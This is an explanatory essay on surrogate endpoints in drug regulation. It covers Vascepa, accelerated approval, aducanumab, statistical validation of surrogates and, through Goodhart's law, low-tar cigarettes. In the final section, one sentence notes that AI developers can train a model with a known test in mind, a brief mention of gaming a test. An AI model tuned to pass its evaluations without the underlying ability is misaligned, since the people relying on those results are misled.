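The REDUCE-IT trial followed 8,179 patients on statins for about five years. In results reported in 2018, 17.2% of the patients on Vascepa had a heart attack, a stroke or another of the events in the primary endpoint, compared with 22.0% on placebo. That is a difference of 4.8 percentage points, or one patient spared an event for about every 21 treated. In December 2019 the FDA approved Vascepa for reducing cardiovascular risk in certain high-risk patients on statins.

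However, the placebo was mineral oil, and patients who took it had rises in LDL cholesterol (the kind that clogs arteries) and in a marker of inflammation. Critics argued that the oil might have harmed these patients, perhaps by reducing their absorption of statins, and so made Vascepa look better than it was. They also pointed to STRENGTH, a trial that compared another fish-oil drug with corn oil in about 13,000 patients and found no benefit. Vascepa's defenders replied that the drug in STRENGTH contained a different mixture of fatty acids, and that the changes in the mineral-oil group were too small to explain such a large difference. The FDA concluded that mineral oil might explain part of the effect but probably not all of it. Only a trial of Vascepa with a different placebo is likely to show how large the true benefit is.

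REDUCE-IT did not show that triglycerides are a good surrogate for heart attacks. Patients on Vascepa seemed to benefit about as much whether or not their triglycerides were below 150 mg/dL after a year, so the drug probably prevents heart attacks mainly in some other way. The drug tested in STRENGTH also lowered triglycerides but did not prevent heart attacks. The FDA was therefore probably right to abandon the endpoint, even though Vascepa later passed a more demanding test.

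The FDA's withdrawal was expensive for Amarin, which had done what the agreement required and then waited six years for the wider approval. If Vascepa works, some patients also missed out on it during those years. But approval in 2013 could have made REDUCE-IT harder to finish, because patients could have obtained the drug without risking a placebo. Pink Sheet's *FDA's Special Protocol Rescissions Get U.S. Capitol, Venture Capital Attention* shows that the issue extended beyond Amarin. Investors fund trials partly because of these agreements, so each withdrawal makes the next agreement worth less to them.

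### Accelerated approval

In ANCHOR, Amarin had sought ordinary approval, for which a surrogate must be well established. Accelerated approval, which the FDA introduced in 1992, requires only a "reasonably likely" surrogate, but the drug must offer something existing treatments do not. The sponsor usually proposes the surrogate, and the FDA judges whether it is good enough. HHS OIG's *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns* (2025), a report by the inspector general of the FDA's parent department, notes that neither federal law nor the FDA has defined exactly how likely "reasonably likely" is. The FDA's drug center granted accelerated approval to 307 drugs between 1992 and 2023.

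The FDA can withdraw the drug if the confirmatory trials fail or the sponsor does not pursue them diligently. But once the drug is on sale, the sponsor has less reason to finish them quickly. According to Crowell & Moring's *New Draft Guidance From FDA*, some sponsors had not settled on a protocol or enrolled any patients more than a year after approval.

Congress responded in 2022 by letting the FDA require that a confirmatory trial be underway before approval. It also gave the agency a faster way to withdraw drugs and created an internal council to keep the agency's decisions consistent. The inspector general found that the council met twice in 2023 and published a one-page report for the year. In May 2026 the FDA had still not finalized its 2024 draft guidance on accelerated approval, according to the trade publication Clinical Leader (2026). However, the agency may be growing more cautious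 about surrogates. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026) notes that in another recent draft, the FDA prefers clinical outcomes where they are feasible and treats surrogates as an alternative.

Whether a company must confirm a drug's benefit after approval depends heavily on how the FDA classifies the surrogate endpoint. Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues (2024), in *Premarket Pivotal Trial End Points and Postmarketing Requirements for FDA Breakthrough Therapies*, examined 157 approvals of drugs that the FDA had singled out as especially promising. The FDA required a study to confirm that the drug worked for all 52 accelerated approvals, but for only 4 of the 61 drugs that received ordinary approval on surrogates alone. Not requiring a study for the other 57 makes sense if their surrogates were well established, but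 nobody had a duty to find out if the FDA was wrong about one.

### The public table of surrogates

A 2016 law, the 21st Century Cures Act, requires the FDA to publish the surrogate endpoints on which it has based approvals. The FDA's table lists the disease, the group of patients, the type of approval and how the drugs work for each one. The FDA updates the table every six months and includes some surrogates that it expects to accept but has not yet used to approve a drug. It warns companies that it will still judge each proposal separately, so a sponsor cannot rely on the table alone to justify an endpoint.

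The table is also an incomplete guide to what the FDA accepts. Mooghali and colleagues found that 51 of the 52 accelerated approvals used a surrogate that the table listed for the same disease, but only 39 of the 61 ordinary approvals did. Ten of the 61 used a surrogate that the table did not list for any disease.

Joshua Wallach, who co-wrote the study, told MDedge that the FDA's table was a good first step toward transparency but lacked a key column, the evidence behind each surrogate. The table also leaves out any surrogate that supported an accelerated approval and then failed in a confirmatory trial. Omitting them helps companies choose endpoints, but it means the table cannot serve as a record of the agency's mistakes.

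### Aducanumab: a surrogate chosen after the trials

The brains of people with Alzheimer's disease contain clumps, or plaques, of a protein called amyloid. Many researchers think that amyloid starts the disease, and doctors can measure the plaques with a scan. Aducanumab, which the drug company Biogen sold as Aduhelm, is an antibody that removes them. In 2015 Biogen began two identically designed phase 3 trials. Their primary endpoint was a clinical rating of patients' thinking and everyday functioning. Biogen stopped both trials in March 2019, after an independent committee's interim analysis indicated that they were unlikely to succeed.

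When Biogen analyzed more of the data, one trial seemed to show that a high dose slowed patients' decline, but the other did not. *The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval* (2022), the report of an 18-month investigation by the House Oversight and Energy and Commerce Committees, describes what followed. In May 2019, Biogen's head of research discussed the findings at a conference with Billy Dunn, the director of the FDA's neuroscience office, who suggested a formal meeting. By June the company and the agency had set up a joint working group, and in the year from July 2019 they had at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges. The investigators found 66 calls and email exchanges that the FDA had not formally recorded.

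In November 2020 the FDA asked its outside advisers about the drug. The agency and Biogen wrote a single briefing document for them, which the FDA had previously done only for cancer drugs on which there was broad agreement. But the FDA's own statisticians doubted the evidence for this drug. At one point FDA staff asked Biogen to move a paragraph written by the agency into the company's part of the document. None of the advisers voted to recommend ordinary approval.

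For nine months the FDA had considered only ordinary approval for Biogen's drug aducanumab. On April 7, 2021, an internal council of senior experts also responded unfavorably. Three weeks later the agency told Biogen that it would consider accelerated approval instead, and on June 7 it approved aducanumab because the drug reduced amyloid plaques. The advisers had met before this change, so they never voted on whether reducing amyloid was enough for approval.

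Almost the reverse happened in ANCHOR, where the company met the agreed endpoint and the FDA then decided the endpoint was inadequate. With aducanumab, the evidence on the agreed clinical endpoint was contradictory, and the FDA turned to a surrogate it already knew the drug had improved. AJMC (2025) reports that the inspector general drew attention to this sequence. Choosing a measure after seeing the results removes much of the protection an endpoint offers, because a drug that affects many things will probably improve at least one of them.

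### Did Biogen shape the decision?

The congressional investigators concluded that the collaboration was inappropriate in some respects. The FDA's internal review had found that the contacts were appropriate overall but "exceeded the norm in some respects", and that the joint document had been a mistake in this case. In a statement to Fortune (2022), the agency defended frequent contact with companies as part of its job. This is a fair point, especially for accelerated approval, where the FDA expects more meetings than usual. The number of contacts does not show who persuaded whom. The missing records and shared drafting are more troubling because they make it hard for outsiders to find out.

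The FDA itself recommended a label covering all people with Alzheimer's disease, although the trials had enrolled only patients in the early stages. Biogen's staff worried that the company would lose credibility if it argued for such a broad label, but the company had "NO plan to push back", according to internal documents. With flecainide, by contrast, 3M had reportedly pressed a reluctant FDA to widen the label. Biogen still had a strong interest in the outcome. It priced the drug at $56,000 a year and estimated that sales could peak at $18 billion a year.

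The inspector general later looked for similar problems in 24 accelerated approvals and found them in three, including aducanumab's. The inspector general's reviewers had picked 10 of the 24 after hearing concerns about them in interviews, so this rate can't be generalized to all accelerated approvals. The inspector general recommended that the FDA define when its new council must advise on an application. The FDA declined, but it accepted a second recommendation to keep better records of meetings.

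Few patients took aducanumab, partly because Medicare, the US health insurance program for older people, decided in 2022 to pay for it only in clinical trials. In January 2024 Biogen announced that it would stop selling the drug and end the unfinished confirmatory trial, which was supposed to settle whether the drug helped patients. Biogen said it was changing its priorities and that safety and effectiveness were not the reason.

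### What later drugs imply about amyloid

Two other antibodies, lecanemab and donanemab, have since provided better evidence for the surrogate. Both removed amyloid and slowed patients' decline in phase 3 trials, as Chen, Hutchison and colleagues (2026) recount in *A review of evidence supporting amyloid beta reduction as a surrogate endpoint*. The FDA gave lecanemab accelerated approval in January 2023 and full approval that July, and gave donanemab full approval in 2024. The benefits were modest. In lecanemab's main trial, patients on the drug declined about 0.45 points less on an 18-point scale over 18 months than patients on placebo. Both drugs can also cause swelling or bleeding in the brain, which amyloid scans do not measure.

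A fourth antibody, gantenerumab, did not significantly slow decline in two phase 3 trials in 2022. Chen and colleagues still count this result in favor of the surrogate, arguing that the amount of amyloid removed and the clinical effect were in line with those of other drugs. Perhaps patients benefit only when a drug clears enough plaque, which would also explain why earlier antibodies that barely reduced amyloid did not work. But the same review describes gantenerumab's effect on plaques as "robust", so a company could have used the surrogate alone to present the drug as a success. Many of the review's authors, including the lead author, are affiliated with Biogen, which also helped develop lecanemab.

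The FDA's decision to rely on amyloid looks better now than it did in 2021, although that does not vindicate how the agency made it. The evidence is still much narrower than for blood pressure, where drugs that work in many different ways have all prevented strokes. The successful Alzheimer's drugs here are all antibodies against amyloid, and they may share some other helpful effect. The FDA's table still lists amyloid reduction for accelerated approval only, and lecanemab and donanemab had to show a clinical benefit to get full approval. But the agency may soon rely more on such markers. In a 2024 draft, it proposed that biomarkers could serve as primary endpoints for people in the earliest stage of the disease, who do not yet have symptoms to measure.

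### How industry negotiates the FDA's own goals

Companies also help to set the standards by which people judge the FDA. Since 1992 they have paid fees that fund much of its drug review, and every five years the agency negotiates a set of performance goals with industry before Congress renews the fees. According to BIO, companies paid more in successive rounds in return for tighter deadlines and new types of meetings. These negotiations produced the deadlines for meetings about endpoints and the 45-day target for special protocol assessments. The goals govern how quickly the FDA responds, not what it decides. But they also affect where its staff spend their time, since a company's request for a meeting comes with a deadline, while the public program for qualifying biomarkers has none tied to the fees.

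The current agreement runs until the end of September 2027, and work on its successor has begun. At the February 2026 conference, participants called for the new agreement to include dedicated money for developing endpoints and biomarkers. Stone said that Congress often uses the renewal to add more aggressive changes than the FDA and industry have negotiated.

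## Why do surrogates fail, and how often?

Doctors often give breast cancer patients drugs before surgery to shrink the tumor. If a pathologist then finds no invasive cancer in the tissue the surgeon removes, the patient has had a "pathological complete response". In 12 trials with 11,955 patients, those with a complete response relapsed or died at less than half the rate of those without one.

The same 12 trials gave almost no evidence that a drug that produces more complete responses will also prevent more relapses and deaths. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) reports that the treatments' effects on complete response explained only about 3% of the variation in their effects on relapse and death. A marker that is excellent for forecasting how a patient will do can therefore be nearly useless for judging a drug.

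### Why correlation is not enough

One reason is that something else may cause both the marker and the outcome. Patients with less aggressive tumors are probably more likely both to have a complete response and to live a long time. Response and survival would then be correlated even if clearing the tumor before surgery did not help patients live longer. Researchers can adjust only for the causes they know about, such as the tumor's stage. Before CAST, cardiologists had adjusted for heart damage and still found that premature beats predicted death.

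A marker can also fail as a surrogate because doctors act on it. A patient without a complete response may get more aggressive treatment after surgery. If that treatment works, a drug with fewer complete responses can end up with the same survival rate as a drug with more. Buyse and colleagues consider this probably the most important reason for failure, and note that it can happen even when the marker lies on the path to the outcome.

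### How a marker can improve while patients do not

The statisticians Thomas Fleming and David DeMets set out the main ways that surrogates fail in *Surrogate end points in clinical trials* (1996). They drew the disease, the marker and the clinical outcome as points joined by arrows, and asked which arrows the treatment affects. A surrogate works best when the disease harms patients only through the marker, and the treatment acts only on that path. It can mislead in several other cases:

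- **The marker lies off the path to harm.** The disease causes both the marker and the harm, but the marker does not cause the harm. A drug can then remove the marker and leave the harm unchanged.
- **The disease harms patients by several paths, and the treatment affects only one.** If the marker tracks that path, it will make the benefit look larger than it is.
- **The treatment causes harm by a path that the marker does not track.** The marker can then improve while patients get worse, as happened in CAST.

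An example with invented numbers shows how the last two work. Suppose 50 of 1,000 untreated patients would die within a year, 30 by the path the marker tracks and 20 by other paths. A drug halves the deaths on the tracked path.

| | Deaths by the tracked path | Deaths by other paths | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No drug | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Drug with no side effects | 15 | 20 | 35 |
| Drug with a side effect that kills 20 | 15 | 40 | 55 |

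Without side effects, the drug cuts total deaths by 30%, not by half. With the side effect, deaths rise from 50 to 55. The marker looks equally good in both cases because it reflects only the path it tracks. The drug does more harm than good if the side effect kills more than 15 people.

The harm would also be hard to notice. A trial would need about 31,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in deaths from 5.0% to 5.5%. CAST needed far fewer because its drugs more than doubled the death rate. A drug with a smaller harmful effect could go through many ordinary trials without anyone realizing it was harmful.

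Surrogates can also make a good drug look useless. *When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes?* (DeMets, Psaty and Fleming, 2020) discusses checkpoint inhibitors, cancer drugs that help the immune system attack tumors. Researchers often judge cancer drugs by progression-free survival, the time a patient lives without the cancer measurably growing or spreading. This measure seems to miss some of the longer-term benefits of checkpoint inhibitors. Across 24 trials, the correlation between the drugs' effects on progression-free survival and on overall survival was only 0.42. The correlation for tumor shrinkage was 0.57.

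### Prentice's criteria

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict definition of a valid surrogate. A trial that tests whether a treatment affects the surrogate should also be a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. Let $Z$ be the treatment a patient receives, $S$ the surrogate and $T$ the true outcome. The definition then requires that the treatment has no effect on $S$ exactly when it has no effect on $T$:

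$$P(S \mid Z) = P(S) \quad \text{if and only if} \quad P(T \mid Z) = P(T)$$

Prentice turned this into conditions that researchers could check. The surrogate has to carry information about the outcome:

$$P(T \mid S) \neq P(T)$$

It also has to capture everything the treatment does to the outcome:

$$P(T \mid S, Z) = P(T \mid S)$$

Once you know a patient's marker reading, knowing which treatment they received should not improve your estimate of their chance of dying. The drug with the side effect fails this condition, because patients who take it die more often than untreated patients with the same reading. Weir and Taylor (2022), in *Informed decision‐making*, describe a further condition, that any effect on the surrogate must change the average risk of the true outcome. This rules out cases where benefits to some patients cancel out harms to others.

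Hardly any real marker meets the criteria for a surrogate. Most drugs affect the body in several ways, so a single marker is unlikely to capture all of their effects. It is also hard to prove that a treatment has no effect on the outcome beyond what the marker captures. A trial with too few patients may miss a remaining effect, and a bad surrogate would then appear to pass.

Statisticians therefore tried to estimate the proportion of a treatment's effect that passes through the surrogate, instead of requiring all of it to. But the estimate can exceed 100%. Suppose the side effect in the example killed 10 people instead of 20. The drug would prevent 15 deaths through the tracked path but only 5 overall, so the marker would "explain" 300% of the benefit. Buyse and colleagues add that newer methods for estimating the proportion depend on untestable assumptions. They conclude that Prentice's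 criteria remain important as ideas but have not produced convincing evidence for any surrogate.

### Comparing trials instead of patients

Researchers today usually test a surrogate by comparing many randomized trials that measured both the surrogate and the true outcome. They plot each trial as a point showing the treatment's effect on the surrogate and its effect on the outcome, then draw the line that best fits the points. If the surrogate is good, trials with large effects on the surrogate will also have large effects on the outcome, and the points will lie close to the line.

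The trial-level $R^2$ measures how close they lie:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\text{variation in outcome effects that the line leaves unexplained}}{\text{total variation in outcome effects}}$$

$R^2$ ranges from 0, where the effect on the surrogate does not predict the effect on the outcome at all, to 1, where it predicts it perfectly. Buyse and colleagues give four results for cancer, which vary widely. In the table, disease-free survival is the time a patient lives without the cancer returning.

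| Cancer and treatment | Surrogate | True outcome | Trials (patients) | $R^2$ (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast, drugs before surgery | Complete response | Survival without relapse or similar events | 12 (11,955) | 0.03 (0.00–0.25) |
| Breast, early HER2-positive, drugs after surgery | Disease-free survival | Overall survival | 8 (21,480) | 0.85 (0.67–1.00) |
| Advanced colorectal, older trials | Progression-free survival | Overall survival | 10 (1,744) | 0.98 (0.88–1.00) |
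| Advanced colorectal, more recent analysis | Progression-free survival | Overall survival | 22 (16,762) | 0.46 (0.24–0.68) |

The two colorectal results suggest that a good surrogate can become less informative even if the measure itself doesn't change. In the older trials, patients had few other treatments once their cancer started growing again. Later patients had more options, which also affected how long they lived.

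Researchers disagree about how high an $R^2$ needs to be. *How to use frailtypack for validating failure-time surrogate endpoints*, a guide to statistical software, recounts two objections from the biostatistician Mitchell Gail and colleagues. The first is that no real surrogate reaches 1, and nobody knows which lower value is good enough. The second is that unless $R^2$ is 1, some uncertainty about the true outcome will remain however many patients a trial enrolls, whereas a trial that measures the true outcome directly can keep reducing its uncertainty by enrolling more.

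The surrogate threshold effect, a more practical measure, is the smallest effect on the surrogate from which researchers can confidently predict a real benefit. To find it, they draw a band around the line showing where a new trial's result would probably fall, then look for the smallest effect at which the whole band lies on the side of benefit.

Suppose past trials show that each one-point fall in a marker goes with 2% fewer deaths, and that predictions are accurate to within 10 percentage points. A drug that lowers the marker by four points would probably change deaths by between an 18% fall and a 2% rise, so it might do harm. A six-point fall predicts between 2% and 22% fewer deaths. The threshold is five points, where the predicted range runs from a 20% fall in deaths to no change. With a poor surrogate, the range is so wide that no plausible drug could lower the marker enough to reach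 the threshold.

Investigators sometimes borrow a threshold from trials in another disease. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, a guideline for researchers, describes a heart failure trial that looked for a 40-meter increase in how far patients could walk in six minutes. The investigators took this figure partly from trials in pulmonary arterial hypertension, a disease of the arteries in the lungs, because nobody had equivalent data for their own patients.

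Trial-level evidence for a surrogate applies only to treatments and patients like those in the original trials, so relying on it elsewhere is risky. DeMets and colleagues warn that a surrogate may fail for a new class of drug, or even for another drug in the same class, if the drug has different side effects. Validating a surrogate this way also requires many trials that measured the true outcome, and a new surrogate usually doesn't have them.

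### How much evidence did the FDA have?

Most research on how well surrogates perform concerns cancer, which accounted for more than 80% of accelerated approvals between 2010 and 2020. The two most common surrogates are progression-free survival and the response rate, the share of patients whose tumors shrink by a set amount.

Abi Jaoude, Kouzy and colleagues (2021), in *Food and Drug Administration approvals in phase 3 Cancer clinical trials*, looked at 790 published trials, 225 of which contributed to an FDA approval. Only 65 of the 225 had overall survival as a primary endpoint, and two had quality of life. The other 158 mostly used surrogates, especially progression-free survival. But trials with surrogates were not clearly more likely to contribute to an approval. About 30% of the trials with these other endpoints contributed to one, compared with 29% of the trials with overall survival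 as a primary endpoint.

Chen, Haslam and Prasad (2020), in *FDA Acceptance of Surrogate End Points for Cancer Drug Approval*, examined how much evidence supported the surrogates. They found 194 approvals between 1992 and mid-2019 that relied on response rate or progression-free survival. In 64 of these, the FDA accepted the surrogate for the first time in that type of cancer. They then searched earlier studies for the correlation between each of these surrogates and overall survival.

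| Correlation with overall survival | First-time approvals |
|---|---|
| None documented | 39 |
| Low (0.7 or less) | 10 |
| Medium (between 0.7 and 0.85) | 1 |
| High (0.85 or more) | 3 |
| Different results in different studies | 11 |

"None documented" means they found no study of the correlation, not that a study had found none. Some missing evidence is unavoidable, since the first drug to use a surrogate can't rely on a long series of earlier trials. Accelerated approval exists for this situation. But of the 49 approvals with a low or undocumented correlation, 26 were regular approvals, for which the FDA is supposed to have stronger evidence.

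Researchers have often found only weak evidence that surrogates predict the outcomes they replace. The Federation of American Scientists cites a review of 15 FDA studies of cancer surrogates, and only one of the studies found a strong correlation with overall survival.

There is less research on other diseases. *Proxy Praxis* (2025), an essay by the think tank Institute for Progress in favor of better surrogates, cites a 2024 review of 37 markers that trials had used for chronic diseases other than cancer. For 22 of them, nobody had published an analysis pooling several trials to see whether effects on the marker matched effects on patients. Only 3 of the other 15 showed consistently strong associations, though this doesn't show that the remaining 34 markers fail.

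### What happened after accelerated approval?

Accelerated approval should provide a better test, because companies have to run further trials. Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024) followed cancer drugs that received accelerated approval between 2013 and 2023 in *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval*. They counted each use of a drug separately, and 46 of these had more than five years of follow-up. They checked whether later trials had shown that patients lived longer or had a better quality of life.

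Trials had shown that 20 of the 46 (43%) helped patients live longer or better, and had not shown this for 19 (41%). Results for the other 7 (15%) were not yet available. Yet the FDA had converted 29 of the 46 to regular approval, so at least 9 received it without evidence of either benefit. Companies or the FDA had withdrawn another 10.

The FDA could convert so many accelerated approvals because it often accepted a surrogate for regular approval too. Of the 48 conversions in the study, 19 relied on overall survival, 21 on progression-free survival, and seven on tumor response. The FDA granted the other one even though the confirmatory trial had failed. A drug can thus get accelerated approval because it shrinks tumors and regular approval because it delays their growth, without anyone showing that patients live longer.

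The program's apparent success therefore depends on what counts as confirmation. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* measures it by the FDA's own decisions. Of 166 accelerated approvals for cancer from 1992 to 2022, the FDA had converted 102 to full approval by August 2024 and 30 had been withdrawn, a 77% success rate among the settled cases. The typical conversion took about three years and the typical withdrawal almost four.

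### What "not confirmed" means

Liu and colleagues' 41% may overstate the share of drugs that don't work. A trial may be too small to detect a modest benefit. Patients in the comparison group may also switch to the new drug, or to another good one, once their cancer grows, which narrows the difference in survival. Cliff acknowledges this problem in *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* (2024), an article from the American Association for Cancer Research. For slower cancers, where later treatments have time to affect survival, Cliff recommends collecting good data on quality of life as well.

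The confirmatory trial may also have studied different patients. In 30 of the 48 conversions, the regular approval covered a different use from the accelerated one, often an earlier stage of treatment. A company may reasonably want to know whether its drug helps the new patients too, but if that trial fails, doctors still don't know whether the drug helps the patients for whom the FDA first approved it.

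The percentages also don't measure how often surrogates fail. A drug might have a real but small effect on a good surrogate and fail to extend life, or it might extend life for reasons unrelated to the surrogate. Only a comparison across trials can separate these possibilities.

Still, the lack of confirmation matters, because companies can keep using an unproven surrogate. In 2016 the FDA gave accelerated approval to eteplirsen, a drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, which progressively weakens boys' muscles. The evidence was a small increase in dystrophin, the protein these patients lack. The FDA's scientific staff and outside advisers had recommended against approval. The Federation of American Scientists reports that three similar drugs later won approval on the same surrogate, before any completed study had confirmed that patients benefited.

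### Do effects shrink after approval?

A drug's effect on the surrogate can be smaller than it first appeared. Wallach, Ciani and colleagues (2018), in *Comparison of treatment effect sizes from pivotal and postapproval trials*, tested this with drugs the FDA approved between 2005 and 2012. They compared 43 pairs of trials, each matching a trial behind an approval to a later trial of the same drug, for the same disease, with the same surrogate.

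In 31 pairs, the surrogate was a continuous measure, such as blood pressure, and on average the effect did not shrink after approval. In the other 12, it was usually a yes-or-no result, such as whether a virus had become undetectable. In those pairs, the odds ratio was on average 1.5 times as large before approval as after. For example, a drug that seemed to triple the odds of success before approval might only double them afterwards.

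This difference is uncertain, because when Wallach and colleagues kept only the pairs that also matched on dose and comparison treatment, the ratio fell to 1.21, which could easily have been due to chance. If effects do shrink, one explanation is that companies and the FDA build approvals around the trials with the best results, some of which were partly due to luck.

The most worrying result may be that the comparison included only three pairs of trials in which the later trial measured a clinical outcome that directly mattered to patients. In all three, the benefit looked much smaller than it had on the surrogate, but three pairs are too few to support a general conclusion.

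### Surrogates that worked

Some surrogates have been extremely useful. *Surrogate endpoints in trials* gives HIV viral load, the amount of the virus in a patient's blood, as an example of an accepted surrogate. It has a strong causal basis, because the virus destroys the immune cells whose loss leads to AIDS. Combinations of drugs that suppressed the virus came into wide use in the mid-1990s, and AIDS deaths in rich countries then fell steeply. Trials that waited for enough patients to become ill or die would have delayed later drugs, and more patients would have died in the meantime.

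Blood pressure has an even longer record. Ellenberg (1993), in *Surrogate endpoints*, notes that lowering it gives patients no immediate benefit. The benefit comes later, in fewer strokes and heart attacks. Both markers lie close to the cause of the harm, and for both, researchers also checked what happened to patients.

A good surrogate can shorten a trial by years. In early HER2-positive breast cancer, a type that often responds to targeted drugs, it takes about 6 years for 20% of patients to relapse or die, and about 13 years for 20% to die. Buyse and colleagues therefore estimate that using disease-free survival (the time until relapse or death) could halve the wait for a trial's results. Since its trial-level $R^2$ is 0.85, regulators would lose relatively little certainty.

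Shorter trials also affect which drugs companies develop. The Institute for Progress cites a 2015 study that compared private research spending on blood cancers, where 92% of approvals relied on surrogates, with spending on solid tumors, where 53% did. Blood cancers attracted 112% more investment. The study estimated that getting a drug to market a year sooner raises research investment by 7% to 23%. Blood cancers and solid tumors differ in other ways, so surrogates may not account for the whole gap. But companies have an obvious reason to avoid diseases where a trial would use up most of a drug's patent term.

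### How many lives does faster approval save?

In *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025) studied 90 uses of cancer drugs that received accelerated approval between 2012 and 2020. They estimated that 178,708 people on Medicare got one of these drugs before the FDA had made a final decision. They used survival results from trials to model how much longer these patients lived than they would have on the older treatments.

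They estimated a gain of 76,164 years of life among Medicare patients alone. That is about five months per person who received a drug early, or about 11 months per person whose drug had a proven survival benefit. Critics who cite only the share of unconfirmed drugs leave out this substantial gain.

Three approvals, two for lung cancer and one for melanoma, accounted for 68% of the gains. More than half of the patients (55%) took drugs that had not been shown to extend life, and 17% took drugs for uses that were later withdrawn. Early access cost Medicare an extra $20.1 billion, or about $263,000 for each year of life gained. The cost per year gained was about $26,000 for melanoma and $4.5 million for breast cancer.

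These estimates depend on some generous assumptions. When a prescription could have been for more than one use, Naci and colleagues assigned it to a use with a proven survival benefit if there was one. They also had to extend survival curves beyond the trial data. But their main measure leaves out improvements in patients' quality of life.

*Real-World Clinical Oncology Outcomes Associated with the Accelerated Approval Pathway* (To, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) found that patients on most of the accelerated-approval drugs it examined did better than patients on existing treatments. Most of the researchers work for the drug company Genentech. The study used records from ordinary care, where nobody assigns patients to treatments at random, so the patients who got the new drugs may have been healthier to begin with. It supports the view that many of these drugs help, but it is weaker evidence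 than a randomized trial.

The case for surrogates is strongest when a few excellent drugs reach patients early and companies quickly test the rest. There has been some progress on speed. Liu and colleagues found that the time from accelerated approval to withdrawal fell from 9.9 years to 3.6 years for drugs approved between 2013 and 2017.

Better evidence for the surrogates themselves would help too, but it takes a long time to produce. In December 2025 the FDA qualified bone mineral density as a surrogate for osteoporosis trials, after a project that began in 2013. The researchers didn't even need new trials, because older ones had routinely measured both bone density and fractures. The Institute for Progress argues that the FDA now demands the most evidence for new surrogates and rarely rechecks the old ones. Companies have little reason to recheck them, since a bad result could threaten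 their products.

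## What happens when a product can be built to pass the agreed test?

A drug company can't change its drug once a trial begins, because a different molecule needs its own trials. Companies choose molecules they expect to do well on the endpoint, but each attempt takes years. A cigarette maker, by contrast, can put larger holes in a filter, run the test again the same day and repeat until the reading is low enough. Carmakers can adjust a car in a similar way, and AI developers can train a model with a known test in mind.

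### Goodhart's law

Writing about British monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart said that a statistical pattern tends to collapse once people use it for control. This is Goodhart's law, now usually stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The pattern held because of how people behaved before they had a reason to change the measure. Early cigarettes that produced less tar in a testing machine probably gave smokers less tar too. Once companies competed for low readings, they looked for designs that lowered the reading whether or not smokers got less tar.

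Goodhart's law describes a tendency, and some measures stay useful after they become targets. Drug companies have tried to lower blood pressure for decades, and drugs that lower it still prevent strokes. A measure probably stays useful longer when the easiest way to improve it also improves the outcome it stands for.

A company can design a product to do well on a test without being dishonest. A carmaker that makes a car lighter to do well on a fuel test also saves fuel on the road. If it tunes the engine to the speeds used in the test, drivers may save less fuel than the result suggests, but the carmaker has broken no rule. It commits fraud if it secretly does something the rules forbid, such as installing software that turns on the pollution controls only during tests. Regulators can punish fraud, but to stop companies from legally designing for the test, they usually have to change the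 test.

### How cigarettes passed the tar test

In 1966 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices advertising, told cigarette companies they could publish tar and nicotine figures if these came from a standard machine test. The machine takes a two-second, 35-milliliter puff once a minute until the cigarette burns down to a set length. A filter traps the smoke particles, and technicians measure the tar and nicotine (Federal Register, 2008). The FTC knew that the machine did not smoke like a person, but it wanted figures that buyers could compare. Most public health officials then believed that less tar would mean less lung cancer.

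Machine-measured tar in US cigarettes fell by more than 60% in the second half of the twentieth century. Manufacturers achieved this partly through filter ventilation, a ring of tiny holes that lets air into the filter and dilutes the smoke. The testing machine leaves these holes open, but smokers can easily cover them with their lips or fingers.

*The Effects of Filter Ventilation and Expanded Tobacco*, a study of Australian cigarettes, used both the standard procedure and a more intense one, in which the machine takes a 55-milliliter puff every 30 seconds with the holes blocked. A simplified calculation for a single puff shows how much the holes matter:

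| Share of the machine's puff that is air from the holes | Smoke in a standard puff | Smoke in an intense puff, holes blocked | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35 ml | 55 ml | 1.6 |
| 50% | 17.5 ml | 55 ml | 3.1 |
| 90% | 3.5 ml | 55 ml | 15.7 |

The calculation shows why the cigarettes with the lowest readings can be the most misleading. It is approximate, because tar does not rise exactly in proportion to the volume of smoke, and few people smoke exactly as the machine does in the intense test.

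Smokers also have a reason to defeat the ventilation, because they are addicted to nicotine. When a cigarette delivers less of it, they compensate by covering the holes, smoking more cigarettes, or taking larger, faster or more frequent puffs. Even when the holes stay open, faster puffs usually draw in a smaller share of air, and smokers tend to puff faster than the standard machine, according to *Approaches for the design of reduced toxicant emission cigarettes*. Since tar and nicotine arrive in a fairly fixed ratio, smokers who get their usual nicotine also get roughly their usual tar.

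How fully smokers compensate is disputed. Baker (2014), who worked for British American Tobacco, argues in *The Development and Significance of Standards for Smoking-Machine Methodology* that compensation is only partial in the short term, so people who switch to low-tar cigarettes take in less. Laboratory studies also find partial compensation at first, but smokers get better at it with practice. Researchers found little or no relationship between a cigarette's nicotine rating and the nicotine absorbed by people smoking brands they chose themselves. That evidence seems more relevant, because people often smoke the same brand for years.

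### What low-tar cigarettes did to disease

Early studies may have made filtered and low-tar cigarettes look safer than they were. In the 1960s and 1970s, epidemiologists found less lung cancer among people who smoked them than among other smokers. But people who chose these brands were often worried about their health, and may have been more likely to quit later. Many of the studies also compared people who smoked the same number of cigarettes a day, which hid some of the harm if switching to a weaker brand made people smoke more.

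The American Cancer Society ran two large studies more than 20 years apart. Smokers in the second study used cigarettes with much lower tar readings but had a higher risk of lung cancer, even after researchers adjusted for how much and how long they had smoked. The National Cancer Institute's *Risks Associated with Smoking Cigarettes with Low Machine-Measured Yields* (2001) concluded that these cigarettes had not significantly reduced disease.

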